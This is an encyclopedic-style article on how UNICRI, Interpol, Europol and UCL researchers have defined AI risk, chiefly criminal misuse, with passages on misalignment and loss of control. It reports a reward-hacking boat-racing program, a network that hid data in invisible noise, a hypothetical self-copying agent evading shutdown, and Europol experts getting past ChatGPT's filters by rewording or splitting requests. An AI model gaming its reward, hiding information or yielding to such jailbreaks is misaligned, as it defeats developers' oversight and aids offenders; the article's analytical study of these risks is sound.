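# How crime and policing research bodies define AI risk

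## The bodies that study crime and how they came to AI

Crime and policing research bodies are organisations, most of them public, that study offending and advise police forces and governments on how to reduce it. Since about 2017, several have published their views on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that does work that used to need human judgement, such as recognising a face, writing a letter or planning a series of actions. Nearly all of this writing is about the danger that criminals will use AI or that police will use it carelessly or unjustly. The writers only occasionally consider that an AI system might cause harm nobody intended, although many researchers who work on keeping advanced AI under human control rank that danger first. Three international bodies, UNICRI, Interpol and Europol, have had the most influence on this writing.

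### What the three bodies may do

The United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), based in Turin, does research, trains officials and advises governments. It does not investigate cases and has no authority over national law. The UN founded it in Rome in 1968 as an institute for "social defence", an older term for preventing crime and treating offenders. Its present terms date from the *Statute of the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute* (1989), issued by the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), an assembly of member states. According to UNICRI's *Governing Body*, a board of trustees approves the work programme and budget and reports to ECOSOC through the Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice, where governments agree UN policy on crime. The institute is formally autonomous, but UNICRI says it aligns its activities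 with the commission's priorities.

UNICRI's funding ties it even more closely to governments. Voluntary contributions funded all of its work in 2017, mainly from Canada, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Thailand, the United States and the European Union, with some from companies and foundations. Little has changed since. UNICRI (2025) reported that ECOSOC again appealed to member states for voluntary contributions in June 2025. The institute can therefore run only the projects for which it finds a donor.

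Interpol, founded in 1923, connects the police forces of 196 countries. Its officers do not make arrests but pass information and requests between national forces, and each country decides under its own law how to respond. Its constitution (Interpol, 1956) sets the aims of promoting mutual assistance between police authorities and helping to suppress "ordinary law crimes". Article 3, which Interpol's *Legal documents* quotes in full, forbids any activity "of a political, military, religious or racial character". Conduct involving AI therefore falls outside Interpol's work if no country has made it a crime, and a dispute over whether governments should slow the technology's development could easily count as political. Member countries pay yearly dues, and governments and other donors also fund particular projects.

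Europol is the European Union's police agency, based in The Hague. It collects and analyses intelligence from the member states' forces and supports their investigations into terrorism and serious cross-border crime. Under the EU treaties, only national authorities can take coercive measures, such as arrests and searches. Europol gets its funding from the EU budget, so it depends far less than UNICRI on finding a donor for each project.

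The three bodies issue several kinds of document, backed by different amounts of evidence. A threat assessment is a periodic report in which a police body judges which crimes are growing and what drives them. Europol's best-known one, on serious and organised crime, draws on cases that police forces have seen. It comes out every four years, and EU governments use it to choose their priorities. A foresight report covers crimes that may come and rests mainly on expert opinion. One example is the 2020 joint report on how criminals might exploit AI, which the UN Innovation Network's *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* summarises. A toolkit gives guidance to practitioners and usually contains no estimate of risk, though the choice of topics shows which risks its writers had in mind. GFCE, a forum of cybersecurity organisations, notes in its profile *The United Nations Interregional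 Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI)* that UNICRI and Interpol wrote a toolkit with EU money for police forces that adopt AI.

### National units and the theories they use

Within countries, three kinds of organisation do the same work. Police agencies employ analysts. At Britain's National Crime Agency, they write a regular assessment of serious and organised crime, based partly on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Governments also run criminology institutes, such as the Australian Institute of Criminology, whose researchers publish their methods along with their findings. Some universities have centres with grants to study future crime. The Dawes Centre for Future Crime at University College London, funded by a charity called the Dawes Trust, studies offences that new technology may make possible. Its academics can speculate more freely than police agencies, which must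 account for how they use their resources.

Much of this research draws on routine activity theory, which the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979. They wanted to explain why burglary and robbery had risen steeply in the United States since 1960 while incomes, schooling and employment had improved. They argued that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all in the same place at the same time. A guardian is anyone whose presence discourages the offence, such as a neighbour, a shop assistant or a constable. Crime could therefore rise without any growth in the number of people inclined to steal. More Americans now spent the day away from home, so houses stood empty, and those houses held more goods that were light enough to carry off. Critics object that the theory takes the offender's motive for granted.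 Its defenders reply that this makes it useful, since an analyst can ask how a change in daily life alters targets and guardians without first settling why people offend.

Situational crime prevention applies the same idea by making particular offences harder, riskier or less rewarding, without trying to change offenders. Ronald Clarke developed it in the research unit of the British Home Office in the 1970s, and car theft is a favourite example. West Germany made steering-column locks compulsory on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and thefts fell by more than half. Britain required them only on new cars, from 1971, and thieves turned to older models. The British result illustrates the standard objection to situational prevention, that offenders blocked from one opportunity will take another. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures and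 found that crime had moved elsewhere in only about a quarter of the observations they examined. In about as many, the benefit had spread to places or targets that the measure did not cover. Steering-lock laws also put the burden of prevention on the product rather than on the police or the car's owner.

### Harm with and without an offender

Both ideas start with a person who wants to commit an offence. Only some of the harms people fear from AI involve such a person, and three terms distinguish these from the rest.

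Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes using an AI system. For example, a fraudster clones a company director's voice, phones the accounts department and orders an urgent payment. This case has an offender, a victim and a crime that was illegal long before the software existed.

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers and users did not intend. In a harmless case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI, an American AI company, trained a program to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. Although nobody had told it to or broken a rule, the program ended up circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, because this earned more points than finishing the race.

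Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. This would happen if an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human direction, copied itself onto rented computers in several countries and kept operating after its developer shut down the original. The boat program was misaligned, but its makers could switch it off at any moment, so they never lost control of it. Loss of control doesn't always start with misalignment either, since a person could deliberately release a self-copying agent. Police would then have a suspect, but they might have none if the agent got loose through an error in training.

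### A briefing at the United Nations

UNICRI encountered both sorts of danger on the same day, early in its work on AI, at an event that grew out of its work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. In October 2014, during the UN General Assembly, UNICRI's *High-level Side Event at the Sixty-ninth Session* (2014) presented Georgia's plan for handling CBRN risks. Georgia was the first country to adopt such a plan under a large EU programme that UNICRI ran to help countries write them. On 7 October 2015, Georgia and UNICRI held a second event at UN headquarters under almost the same title, with the words "and the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence" added. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford noted at the time that its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the AI briefing with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder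 of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies.

UNICRI's account of the meeting, in *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015), presented AI mainly as a terrorism risk. UNICRI reported 130 participants from more than 65 countries and devoted most of the account to the national plans. In the single paragraph on AI, it warned that the technology would attract terrorist organisations and other non-state groups, above all because autonomous machines could deliver CBRN materials to a target. Cindy Smith, the institute's director, spoke of a collective duty to prevent "the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs". UNICRI did not mention Bostrom, Tegmark or superintelligence, meaning AI whose abilities greatly exceed those of humans.

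Bostrom spoke about superintelligence. The fullest press report, by the technology site Gizmodo (which put the meeting a week too late), has him telling delegates that such systems could plausibly become very powerful, and that the obvious ways of controlling them fail on closer inspection. He called this the control problem, "currently open, unsolved", and argued that people would need the means of control before they built the systems. He asked for a new field of research on the problem, close cooperation between safety researchers and developers, and a commitment to build such AI for the common good. He also placed the matter among existential risks, those that threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. His own university's report, Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015), focused on existential risks.

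Less of Tegmark's talk survives in print. Tegmark (2015), in *AI safety at the United Nations*, wrote only that the two had been invited to speak "about how to avoid AI risk". Gizmodo instead quoted an article that Tegmark had published in 2014 with Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek. The four had written that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, whereas "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". UNICRI recorded the first concern, although its guests had come to talk about the second.

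One event notice is limited evidence. UNICRI was writing for diplomats about CBRN plans, and an institute that helps governments keep dangerous materials from terrorists had reason to dwell on terrorists. A year later, Irakli Beridze, the adviser who had started the programme, named both speakers in his slides for a talk in The Hague. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze, 2016) includes a slide titled "An Existential Risk?". The slides just before it showed a drone that had landed on the Japanese prime minister's office in April 2015 carrying radioactive material, and the unexplained drones over French nuclear sites the previous winter. At the end of 2016, then, both ideas of risk were still in the programme, though Beridze presented existential risk as a question and the drones as incidents that had happened.

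### From a broad plan to a crime centre

UNICRI has given both 2014 and 2015 as the year the programme began. Its early scope was wide. At a course for journalists in The Hague in March 2016, described in UNICRI's *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), speakers discussed robots in childcare, surgery, policing and war before an audience from nearly 30 countries. On 29 September 2016 Smith announced to the General Assembly that UNICRI was opening the first UN centre on AI and robotics. UNICRI said the centre's aim was to improve understanding of the technology's "risk-benefit duality", and did not mention crime in that statement. The planned activities included a risk assessment, training, expert meetings and help with the UN's development goals.

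The scope was still wide a year later. When Smith and a Dutch ambassador signed the agreement to host the centre on 7 September 2017, UNICRI (2017) listed health, education, energy, economic inclusion, social welfare and the environment as fields that AI would change, followed by crime prevention and security. Newspapers described the centre as a general monitor of AI risks. The Guardian's report, reprinted in MyJoyOnline's *Robots could destabilise world through war and unemployment, says UN*, covered risks from mass unemployment to robots in the hands of criminals or rogue states. In International Business Times' *Robots and artificial intelligence could destabilise the world, warns UN research institute*, Beridze said that the centre would not call for a ban or a brake on technology.

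The centre's focus then narrowed. UNICRI's web page *Centre on Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, from some time after the opening, gives the centre's purpose as addressing AI "from the perspective of crime and security". In July 2018 the centre and Interpol held their first joint meeting, in Singapore, which UNICRI and Interpol's *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Law Enforcement* (2019) describes. Companies showed police officers autonomous patrol vehicles and software for detecting suspicious behaviour. Beridze, by then head of the centre, discussed the meeting with the Global Initiative (2018), a research network on organised crime, and said that since the opening in 2017 the focus had been on "criminal justice, crime prevention and security in general". The September 2017 announcement does not fully support that account. At the formal launch in The Hague's Peace Palace in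 July 2019, UNICRI (2019) gave the centre's final aim as contributing to "a future free of violence and crime".

UNICRI's settled account of AI risk appears in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, its centre's web page in 2026. There the institute warns that the technology may be "misused by malicious actors, or misapplied by legitimate actors" who lack proper safeguards, so in both cases a person is at fault. The centre's earlier web page also stated that AI and robotics "themselves present an inherent potential for physical harm to humans", and raised the concern that automation would put people out of work and so increase migration and crime. UNICRI has dropped both passages. It still lists "unforeseen outcomes such as from the autonomous use of force" among open concerns, which is the closest the current page comes to describing harm with no person at fault.

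Neither UNICRI nor Beridze explained the change in any of these accounts. The closest thing to a reason is on the earlier web page, where the institute complained that there was no international discussion of AI from a law enforcement and national security perspective. That would explain why it took up the subject, but not why it dropped the others.

UNICRI's mandate as a crime institute answering to a crime commission would pull its AI work towards crime, but it cannot explain the timing, because the mandate was the same in 2015, when UNICRI invited Bostrom, and in 2017, when it wrote about health and energy. At about the time the focus narrowed, the centre opened a permanent office in The Hague, a city with many courts and police agencies, including Europol, and gained Interpol as a partner. It also had funding from the Dutch foreign ministry, the city of The Hague and 1QBit, a Canadian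 computing company whose representative Landon Downs had spoken at UNICRI's General Assembly event in October 2016. The European Commission later paid for the police toolkit, and UNICRI (2022) named the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates as its partner in a scheme to help police find abused children. Police forces and interior ministries want help with crime, and an institute that depends on voluntary contributions has good reason to provide it. This explanation is an inference from dates and donors, and no published statement by UNICRI or its funders confirms it.

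Demand from victims or investigators is a weaker explanation for the centre's focus on criminal misuse, because there were so few cases. Around the time of the formal launch, Beridze conceded in *UNICRI Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* that the use of these technologies in crime and terrorism had "yet to be substantially identified", but argued for preparing anyway. Criminal misuse was still mostly hypothetical, so the centre's first task was to work out what criminals might do.

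## AI as a tool of offenders: the first definitions, 2018 to 2022

The first widely read list of what criminals might do with AI came more from AI and existential risk researchers than from criminologists. In February 2018, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI, Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and others published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They expected such use to grow quickly over the next decade and divided the threats into digital, physical and political ones. UNICRI and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT) later adopted this scheme in *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021). They acknowledged that AI causes trouble through "both intended and unintended actions", but used "malicious use" only for intentional harm.

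From 2018 to 2022, police bodies and crime researchers focused on the harm people could cause deliberately with AI. Nearly all of this work came out before November 2022, when ChatGPT made a capable text generator available to the general public. Enough time has passed to check many of the forecasts.

### Uses and abuses

The fullest early statement from the police side is the joint report *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*. Europol's cybercrime centre, UNICRI and Trend Micro, a company that sells security software, published it in November 2020. By their account, the project began with the question "Has anyone witnessed any examples of criminals abusing artificial intelligence?"

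*Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 report by Europol, UNICRI and Trend Micro, distinguishes malicious uses of AI from malicious abuses. In a malicious use, an offender employs AI to further an attack, for example to automate a break-in to a computer network. In a malicious abuse, an offender attacks or tricks an AI system that somebody else runs, such as the voice assistant in a stranger's house. The press release (UNICRI, 2020) uses computer security terms for the same distinction, calling AI an "attack vector" in the first case and an "attack surface" in the second.

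Voice cloning can be a use of AI, or both a use and an abuse. In March 2019 the head of a British energy company sent nearly £200,000 to a bank account in Hungary because a caller had used AI to imitate his chief executive's voice. This was a use, since the fraudster used AI as a tool to deceive a person. If the same fraudster played a customer's cloned voice to a bank that identifies callers by how they sound, the call would also be an abuse, because it would deceive an AI system. The joint report includes this second case among its future scenarios. According to the report, voice checks have cut some kinds of account fraud by as much as 90 per cent. It also describes a race between software that clones voices and software that detects clones.

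Face recognition gives the opposite case, in which an offender abuses AI without using it. Fans of the American hip-hop duo Insane Clown Posse paint their faces black and white, and the pattern can make recognition software misplace the jaw. A robber who copied them would be abusing an AI system using only face paint. Morphed passport photographs are harder to classify because they can involve both use and abuse. An offender uses AI to blend two people's faces into one picture, and both people can then travel on the same passport. Making the picture is a use, and getting it past an automatic border gate is an abuse. If the traveller shows the passport to an officer instead, there is only a use.

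The division therefore depends on what the offender deceives or attacks. The writers did not apply it consistently. Their long case study on deepfakes lists the energy company fraud under the "abuse" of the technology, although by their own definition it was a use. The division is still helpful because it fits routine activity theory closely. In a use, AI makes the offender more capable, while in an abuse the AI system is either the target or a guardian the offender has to get past, like the border gate. Both still involve a motivated offender, the theory's first requirement.

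### Present cases and future scenarios

The joint report also separates the present from the future. Its stated plan was to use documented cases and research for the present, and scenarios considered likely but with "no evidence or literature yet" for the future. Readers could in principle see which claims were based on something that had happened.

The paper's "present" half included techniques that no criminal had used, because it counted laboratory demonstrations such as DeepLocker, which IBM researchers built in 2018. Malware aimed at a particular victim normally checks whether it has reached the right computer, and analysts who find that check learn who the target was. DeepLocker replaces the check with a neural network, a program that learns its task from examples and stores what it has learned as tables of numbers. The network uses images, sound and other data about its surroundings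 to produce a decryption key. Only the intended victim's surroundings produce the right key, so the harmful part stays encrypted everywhere else, and analysts cannot read the target's identity from the tables. The paper called techniques of this kind "proof that criminals are already taking steps" towards AI, although they showed only that security researchers were doing so.

The evidence about real offenders came from three places. The first was a workshop in March 2020 with police officers from Europol's international cybercrime taskforce, members of its advisory groups and staff of the International Criminal Court. The three organisations combined the workshop discussions with their own research and reported no vote or ranking.

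The second was a review of underground forums, where criminals advertise and ask for help. It found that AI was not yet a significant topic there, and that most of the examples were petty. One seller offered bots that imitate human listeners on Spotify to collect royalties for chosen songs. Others wanted software that aims for the player in online games. A tool called XEvil, which solves the distorted-letter puzzles (CAPTCHAs) that websites use to keep out bots, rented for 4,000 roubles a week, then about 54 dollars. One advertisement promised to clone a voice from five seconds of recording. Several of the tools discussed were open-source projects that anyone could download, and a forum question about how to run one is weak evidence that the person asking ever succeeded.

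The third method, the closest to a test, was to search for machine learning in malware already in circulation. Trend Micro's researchers wrote detection rules for three popular machine learning toolkits, TensorFlow, PyTorch and RapidMiner, and ran them over VirusTotal, a very large online collection of suspicious files. To avoid false alarms, they counted a file only if at least two antivirus programs had flagged it. The first runs produced only false hits, and the refined rules found nothing. Because malware might instead send queries to an online AI service, the researchers also searched Trend Micro's records for malicious programs that contacted the AI services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Yandex and others. Again they found none. They suggested that criminals might avoid these services because of the cost or for fear that the connections would expose them.

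The report correctly adds that a search like this cannot prove that AI malware does not exist. The rules were also crude. The one for PyTorch looked for the words "import torch" in Python files, so it would have missed malware written in another language or with its text disguised. Still, these searches were the only part of the exercise that could have found AI malware in the wild, and they found none. In the press release, a Trend Micro executive said that AI was "already being used" for guessing passwords, breaking CAPTCHAs and cloning voices, whereas the report's conclusion calls the attacks it describes "mostly theoretical". Critics of police partnerships with security vendors emphasize such differences in tone.

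Deepfakes supplied the best evidence of real harm, but even there the writers were struck by how little crime they found. A survey in September 2019 by the company Deeptrace had counted about 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them pornographic. The other cases were a handful of frauds and political scandals. The writers gave three reasons: viewers soon expose a fake, a convincing one takes skill to make, and criminals already had cheaper methods that worked. They warned that making a convincing fake would take less skill as the tools improved.

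Their recommendations fall under five headings. Police and the security industry should use AI against crime. Researchers should keep mapping the threat and rank the dangers so that responses target the worst. Designers should build security and privacy into AI systems from the start, test them in closed environments and agree on technical standards. Governments should write rules that do not depend on a particular technology or obstruct its good uses, keep police use of AI under effective oversight, and "de-escalate politically loaded rhetoric" about AI in cybersecurity. Public bodies and companies should work together and teach people about the threat. None of the recommendations is for AI developers to test models for criminal uses before release or to hold back dangerous ones, although the writers had described GPT-3, the text generator OpenAI released in June 2020, as possibly "the next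 deepfake" in its impact.

### University College London's ranking

The Dawes Centre for Future Crime had already tried to rank AI-enabled crimes by how much concern they warranted, which neither the workshop nor the forum reading did. It published its ranking in the journal *Crime Science* in August 2020. According to University College London's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), the ranking was meant to let policymakers act before new "crime harvests", the waves of offending that follow a new product until somebody secures it.

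The ranking came out of a two-day residential workshop in February 2019. The 31 participants were 14 academics, 10 people from government, defence and policing, including the Home Office and the National Crime Agency, and 7 from private companies. Nearly all worked in Britain. They looked up to 15 years ahead and could include threats that were not yet illegal, since laws might change. The organisers collected most of the candidate crimes from research, news and fiction, and the participants added others.

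Small mixed groups scored each crime on four dimensions:

- **Harm**: the damage to victims or to society.
- **Criminal profit**: how far the crime achieves the offender's aim, whether that is money, terror or somebody's disgrace.
- **Achievability**: how feasible the crime is, given the technology and data it needs.
- **Defeatability**: how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. Despite the name, a high score means that it is difficult to defeat.

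The groups did not hand out marks freely. They placed notes on a grid with one space at each end and four in the middle, which forced them to single out the extremes and spared them arguments over the middling cases. The organisers turned the positions into numbers from −3 to +3, averaged them across the groups, merged crimes that were nearly the same and put the four dimensions on a common scale. They then calculated each crime's severity as

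severity = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit).

The first sum stands for how likely the crime is to succeed and the second for how bad it would be. Severity is the smaller of the two, so a crime ranks high only if it is both likely to succeed and harmful. An easy but trivial crime that scores 2 on the first sum and −1 on the second has a severity of −1, whereas an average would have given 0.5. The same rule lowered the ranking of "market bombing", an attempt to crash a financial market with rapid trades, which the participants thought very harmful but very hard to carry out.

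Of the 18 categories, audio and video impersonation ranked highest, with high scores on all four dimensions. Five others were also in the highest group: driverless vehicles used as weapons, phishing messages that AI tailors to each recipient, attacks on AI systems that control things such as power or traffic, large-scale blackmail, and fake news written by AI. The lowest group contained small robots that enter through a letterbox to steal keys, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking, ways of evading police software, and exploiting biases in recommendation systems. Forgery of art and music ranked last. The Police Foundation's *AI enabled future crime* (2020), a summary for a policing audience, stressed that offenders have an ideal setting because people conduct much of their lives online.

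The method is clear enough for others to repeat, unlike that of most foresight reports. However, it measures the opinions of 31 people in one week, and the organisers acknowledged that current events had shaped the discussion. During the workshop, a newspaper reported that OpenAI thought its new text generator too dangerous to release, and the organisers cited the story to support the high achievability score they recorded for fake news.

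The scoring also favoured crimes with many victims over crimes that ruin one person's life. Participants rated the harm of AI-assisted stalking as low because each case has a single victim. The organisers' account of impersonation covers tricks to get money from elderly parents, requests for access to secure systems, and fake videos of public figures. It has no category for sexual deepfakes of real women, which Deeptrace counted later that year as by far the most common kind of deepfake.

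### Terrorism and deepfakes, 2021 and 2022

UNICRI next applied the same thinking to terrorism in two reports, which it launched with the UN's counter-terrorism office at an online event on 29 June 2021 (Digital Watch, *Building Knowledge on Counter-Terrorism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). UNOCT and UNICRI's *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Japan funded, is an introduction to using AI against terrorist material online. It was written for agencies in South and South-East Asia, whose experience with the technology was probably limited. *Algorithms and Terrorism*, which received money from Saudi Arabia, dealt with what terrorists might do with AI.

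The main finding of the second report was that there was no clear evidence of any terrorist organisation using AI directly. The closest examples UNICRI and its partner could cite were Islamic State's remotely piloted drones and its experiments with remote-controlled cars. They treated a threat as a combination of intention and capability, and could establish neither with confidence. They noted that guns and bombs are cheap and dependable, whereas many AI projects fail, and quoted a warning that consultants and companies have an interest in raising alarm. They still advised erring on the side of caution, citing the American commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which had blamed a failure of imagination.

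At an online meeting in February 2021, 27 specialists were asked how likely terrorists were to use AI maliciously. Twelve (44 per cent) answered "very likely", and the other 15 "somewhat likely". They also rated three fictional stories on a scale from 0 to 5. A bombing by extremists who cross borders on morphed passports scored 3.8, a cyberattack that spoils a country's vaccines 3.1, and a swarm of drones that uses face recognition to find and kill an activist 2.8. The experts gave the highest score to the story in which AI has the smallest role, since it only improves the forged passports and the bombs are ordinary.

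Four years later, Koithara's Indian newspaper article *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'* presented *Algorithms and Terrorism*, the source of these figures, as a new report of May 2025. The experts had voted before ChatGPT existed, and fewer than half of them had chosen "very likely".

Europol returned to deepfakes in April 2022 with *Facing reality? Law enforcement and the challenge of deepfakes*, from its Innovation Lab, the unit that follows new technology for European police forces. It repeated the familiar list of frauds, forged documents and sexual images, but gave more attention to the effects of deepfakes on police work. Courts rely on recordings, so investigators would have to show that a video was genuine before using it, and suspects could dismiss real footage as fake. Europol also implicitly criticised the EU's draft law on AI, which put police software for detecting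 deepfakes in its strictly regulated "high-risk" class, while people who made deepfakes would mostly just have to label them. The report's most widely repeated claim, that as much as 90 per cent of online content might be synthetic by 2026, came from outside experts, and Europol did not test it.

### How the forecasts have fared

The forecasts about impersonation have held up best. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, paid about 25 million dollars after a video meeting with deepfakes of his colleagues. The joint report had suggested that a fake would do most damage just before an election, too late to refute it. Two days before Slovakia voted in September 2023, a recording spread online in which a party leader seemed to discuss rigging the result. Its effect on the vote is unclear. The report's scenario of AI-made sexual images of children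 has also come true. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child sexual abuse material (CSAM), reported finding nearly 3,000 criminal AI-made images on one dark web forum.

The report also predicted that a program able to write code would help people with bad intentions and little skill. In May 2024 Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man without technical training who had used chatbots to write malicious software. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware, called LameHug, that used a language model on an internet service to generate commands, then ran them on the victim's machine. Trend Micro's researchers had looked for this behaviour in 2020, found none, and recommended watching for it.

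Terrorists have used AI more simply than the fiction of 2021 suggested. After a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025, American investigators said he had asked an AI chatbot about explosives. *Algorithms and Terrorism* has headings for drones, bioweapons, cryptocurrency and passports, but none for asking a chatbot for instructions.

The physical scenarios have been the least accurate. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but there is no well-documented case of a terrorist using one as a weapon, which University College London's participants placed in their top group of threats. Nor is there one of terrorists using drone swarms that hunt by face recognition, or of criminals using the letterbox robots. One scenario has happened in a milder form. The joint report described criminals trapping self-driving cars by exploiting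 their obedience to road markings, and in 2023 protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Forged music, at the bottom of the London ranking, has proved more lucrative than the participants expected. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a man with collecting more than 10 million dollars in royalties by having bots play AI-generated songs, a scheme similar to the Spotify one that Trend Micro found on the forums.

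On the whole, the forecasters were better at predicting crimes that need only a computer and a victim who trusts what they see or hear, and they overrated crimes that need special machinery. They could say little about numbers, and none of their methods would have measured how much of a given crime AI was responsible for.

### When no offender is at fault

All of these works describe AI systems doing things their makers did not want, and in nearly every case the writers bring the discussion back to criminals. The clearest example is in the present-day half of the joint report. In 2017 researchers at Stanford and Google trained a neural network, CycleGAN, to turn satellite photographs into street maps and then rebuild the photographs from the maps. A street map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so the rebuilt photographs should have lost detail, but they contained features that were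 not visible in the maps. The network had encoded the missing information in the maps as noise too faint for people to see, because its training rewarded accurate rebuilding and did nothing to prevent this method.

The report says the network "learned how to cheat", which is the same kind of misalignment as the boat-racing program's endless circling. It concludes instead that criminals might hide information in the same way. It also notes that careless developers could fail to notice what a network was storing, a risk that requires no criminal, but it does not develop the point.

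The conclusion also uses the phrase "possible loss of control". There it means that people will have less command over daily life as they hand more of it to automatic systems, which would give criminals more to attack. The example given is share trading, where programs can already amplify a sudden fall in prices. The concern was that someone might provoke such a fall for gain, although markets have also crashed in minutes without anyone planning it.

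UNICRI and UNCCT treated Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in the same way. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew it almost at once, after users fed it racist and misogynistic language and it began to repeat what it had learned. The two bodies classed the episode as an abuse, with the users as attackers. That is partly fair, but the users probably committed no crime, and they succeeded because the chatbot was designed to learn from strangers without a filter.

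The Dawes Centre came closest to including dangers from AI that don't involve a human offender. When its researchers sorted their examples before the workshop, one of their labels was "AI blowback". They then merged the labels into the workshop's themes, and all 18 categories that the participants finally ranked involve a human offender. Threats did not have to be illegal, so the rules would have allowed a category without one.

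*Algorithms and Terrorism* has a short passage on superintelligence in its chapter explaining what AI is. The passage cites Bostrom's 2014 book and mentions that some experts think superintelligent machines could threaten humanity's existence. The chapter that classifies threats does not cover superintelligence.

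## AI as an accelerator of organised crime: threat assessments since 2023

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, police analysts could test for themselves what a criminal might do with a capable text generator, and Europol did so within months. By 2025 Europol described AI as one of three forces changing organised crime in Europe, and by 2026 it warned that police were falling further behind the criminals who used AI.

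### Europol tries out a chatbot

Europol's Innovation Lab held workshops for colleagues in organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism, intelligence analysis and information technology. They gave ChatGPT criminal requests and examined its answers. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from vast amounts of text and uses them to produce new text. Europol published the results as *ChatGPT* (2023) on 27 March, with a longer version for police only. The Lab had ChatGPT write the paper's definitions of artificial intelligence and neural networks.

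The experts singled out fraud, disinformation and cybercrime, according to the cybersecurity news site Security Affairs. Phishing messages trick people into handing over passwords or money, and bad spelling had long made many of them easy to spot. With the chatbot, a person with basic English could now write to a victim in the style of a bank or a company director. The experts noted that the chatbot could also produce propaganda quickly and in bulk, and found that it could write simple malicious programs for people who could not code. They cited a December 2022 demonstration in which the security company Check Point used it to prepare a whole attack, from the deceptive email to remote control of the victim's computer.

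OpenAI had built filters to block harmful requests, but the experts bypassed many of them by rewording a request or splitting it into steps that looked harmless. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month, the experts tried the same criminal uses again. OpenAI had presented the newer model as less likely to answer such requests, yet every use still worked, and some answers were more advanced. This repeat test is the paper's best evidence because it compared two versions of a product on the same tasks.

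Europol's workshops could not show how much ChatGPT would help a criminal. Europol acknowledged that all the information ChatGPT provided was already freely available online, but argued that being able to ask follow-up questions and get specific steps would make crime significantly easier. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more an offender can do with AI than with other available tools. To measure uplift, Europol would have had to give one group of novices ChatGPT and another a search engine, then compare their results. It used experts, who could already judge the answers, and had no comparison group.

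Two of its conclusions went further than the 2020 joint report. The earlier report had called in general terms for public bodies and companies to work together, while this one argued that police forces and child protection charities should help developers improve the filters on their models. It also predicted "dark LLMs", language models without safeguards that criminals would host for one another, and said they might become an important criminal business. By that summer, sellers on underground forums were advertising such models under names like WormGPT and FraudGPT.

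### A catalyst and a "velocity gap"

Europol took a much firmer tone two years later in its *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), known as the SOCTA. It says that the "DNA" of organised crime is changing, and that organised crime is destabilising society, growing online and accelerating because of AI and other new technologies. It describes AI as a "catalyst" that lets people commit crimes they could not have committed before, since anyone can now produce a cloned voice, a message in a foreign language or an abusive image without technical skill. It also describes AI as a driver of efficiency that lets existing criminals reach more victims with fewer people.

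Europol's Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment (SOCTA) makes stronger claims about AI's role in some crimes than in others. Three of its seven key threats take place mainly online: cyber-attacks, online fraud and child sexual exploitation. For the other four, migrant smuggling and trafficking in drugs, firearms and waste, it describes relevant uses of AI as "on the horizon". Its claims also vary among the online crimes. It states as fact that automation and AI have driven fraud to an unprecedented scale, but says that AI "will start playing" a larger part in cyber-attacks as the technology improves.

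Europol's yearly report on cybercrime, the Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA), described more of this as already happening. The latest edition, the eleventh, is dated 28 April 2026 (Riehle, *IOCTA 2026*, 2026). Titled *The evolving threat landscape* (Europol, 2026), it covers crime in 2025 and describes several uses of AI as established. Fraudsters use AI to personalise their stories and to impersonate bank helpdesks and police officers, and call centres that run frauds use it to write scripts and code.

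Voice bots make fraudulent call centres more efficient. According to Europol, criminals increasingly use bots to make first contact with large numbers of people and pass only promising victims to human operators. The operators then spend their time on people who are already partly persuaded, rather than on strangers who mostly hang up. In the terms of routine activity theory, the same number of motivated offenders can find many more suitable targets.

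The prediction about criminal language models has partly come true. The IOCTA calls the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software, an important hub for models that criminals have built or altered to remove the usual limits. Sellers can tailor these models by adding malware samples or fraud guides. The IOCTA also reports that fraudsters often rely on public models whose safeguards they have bypassed, and considers this a weakness in their operations. An offender who depends on a company's chatbot can lose access if the company notices.

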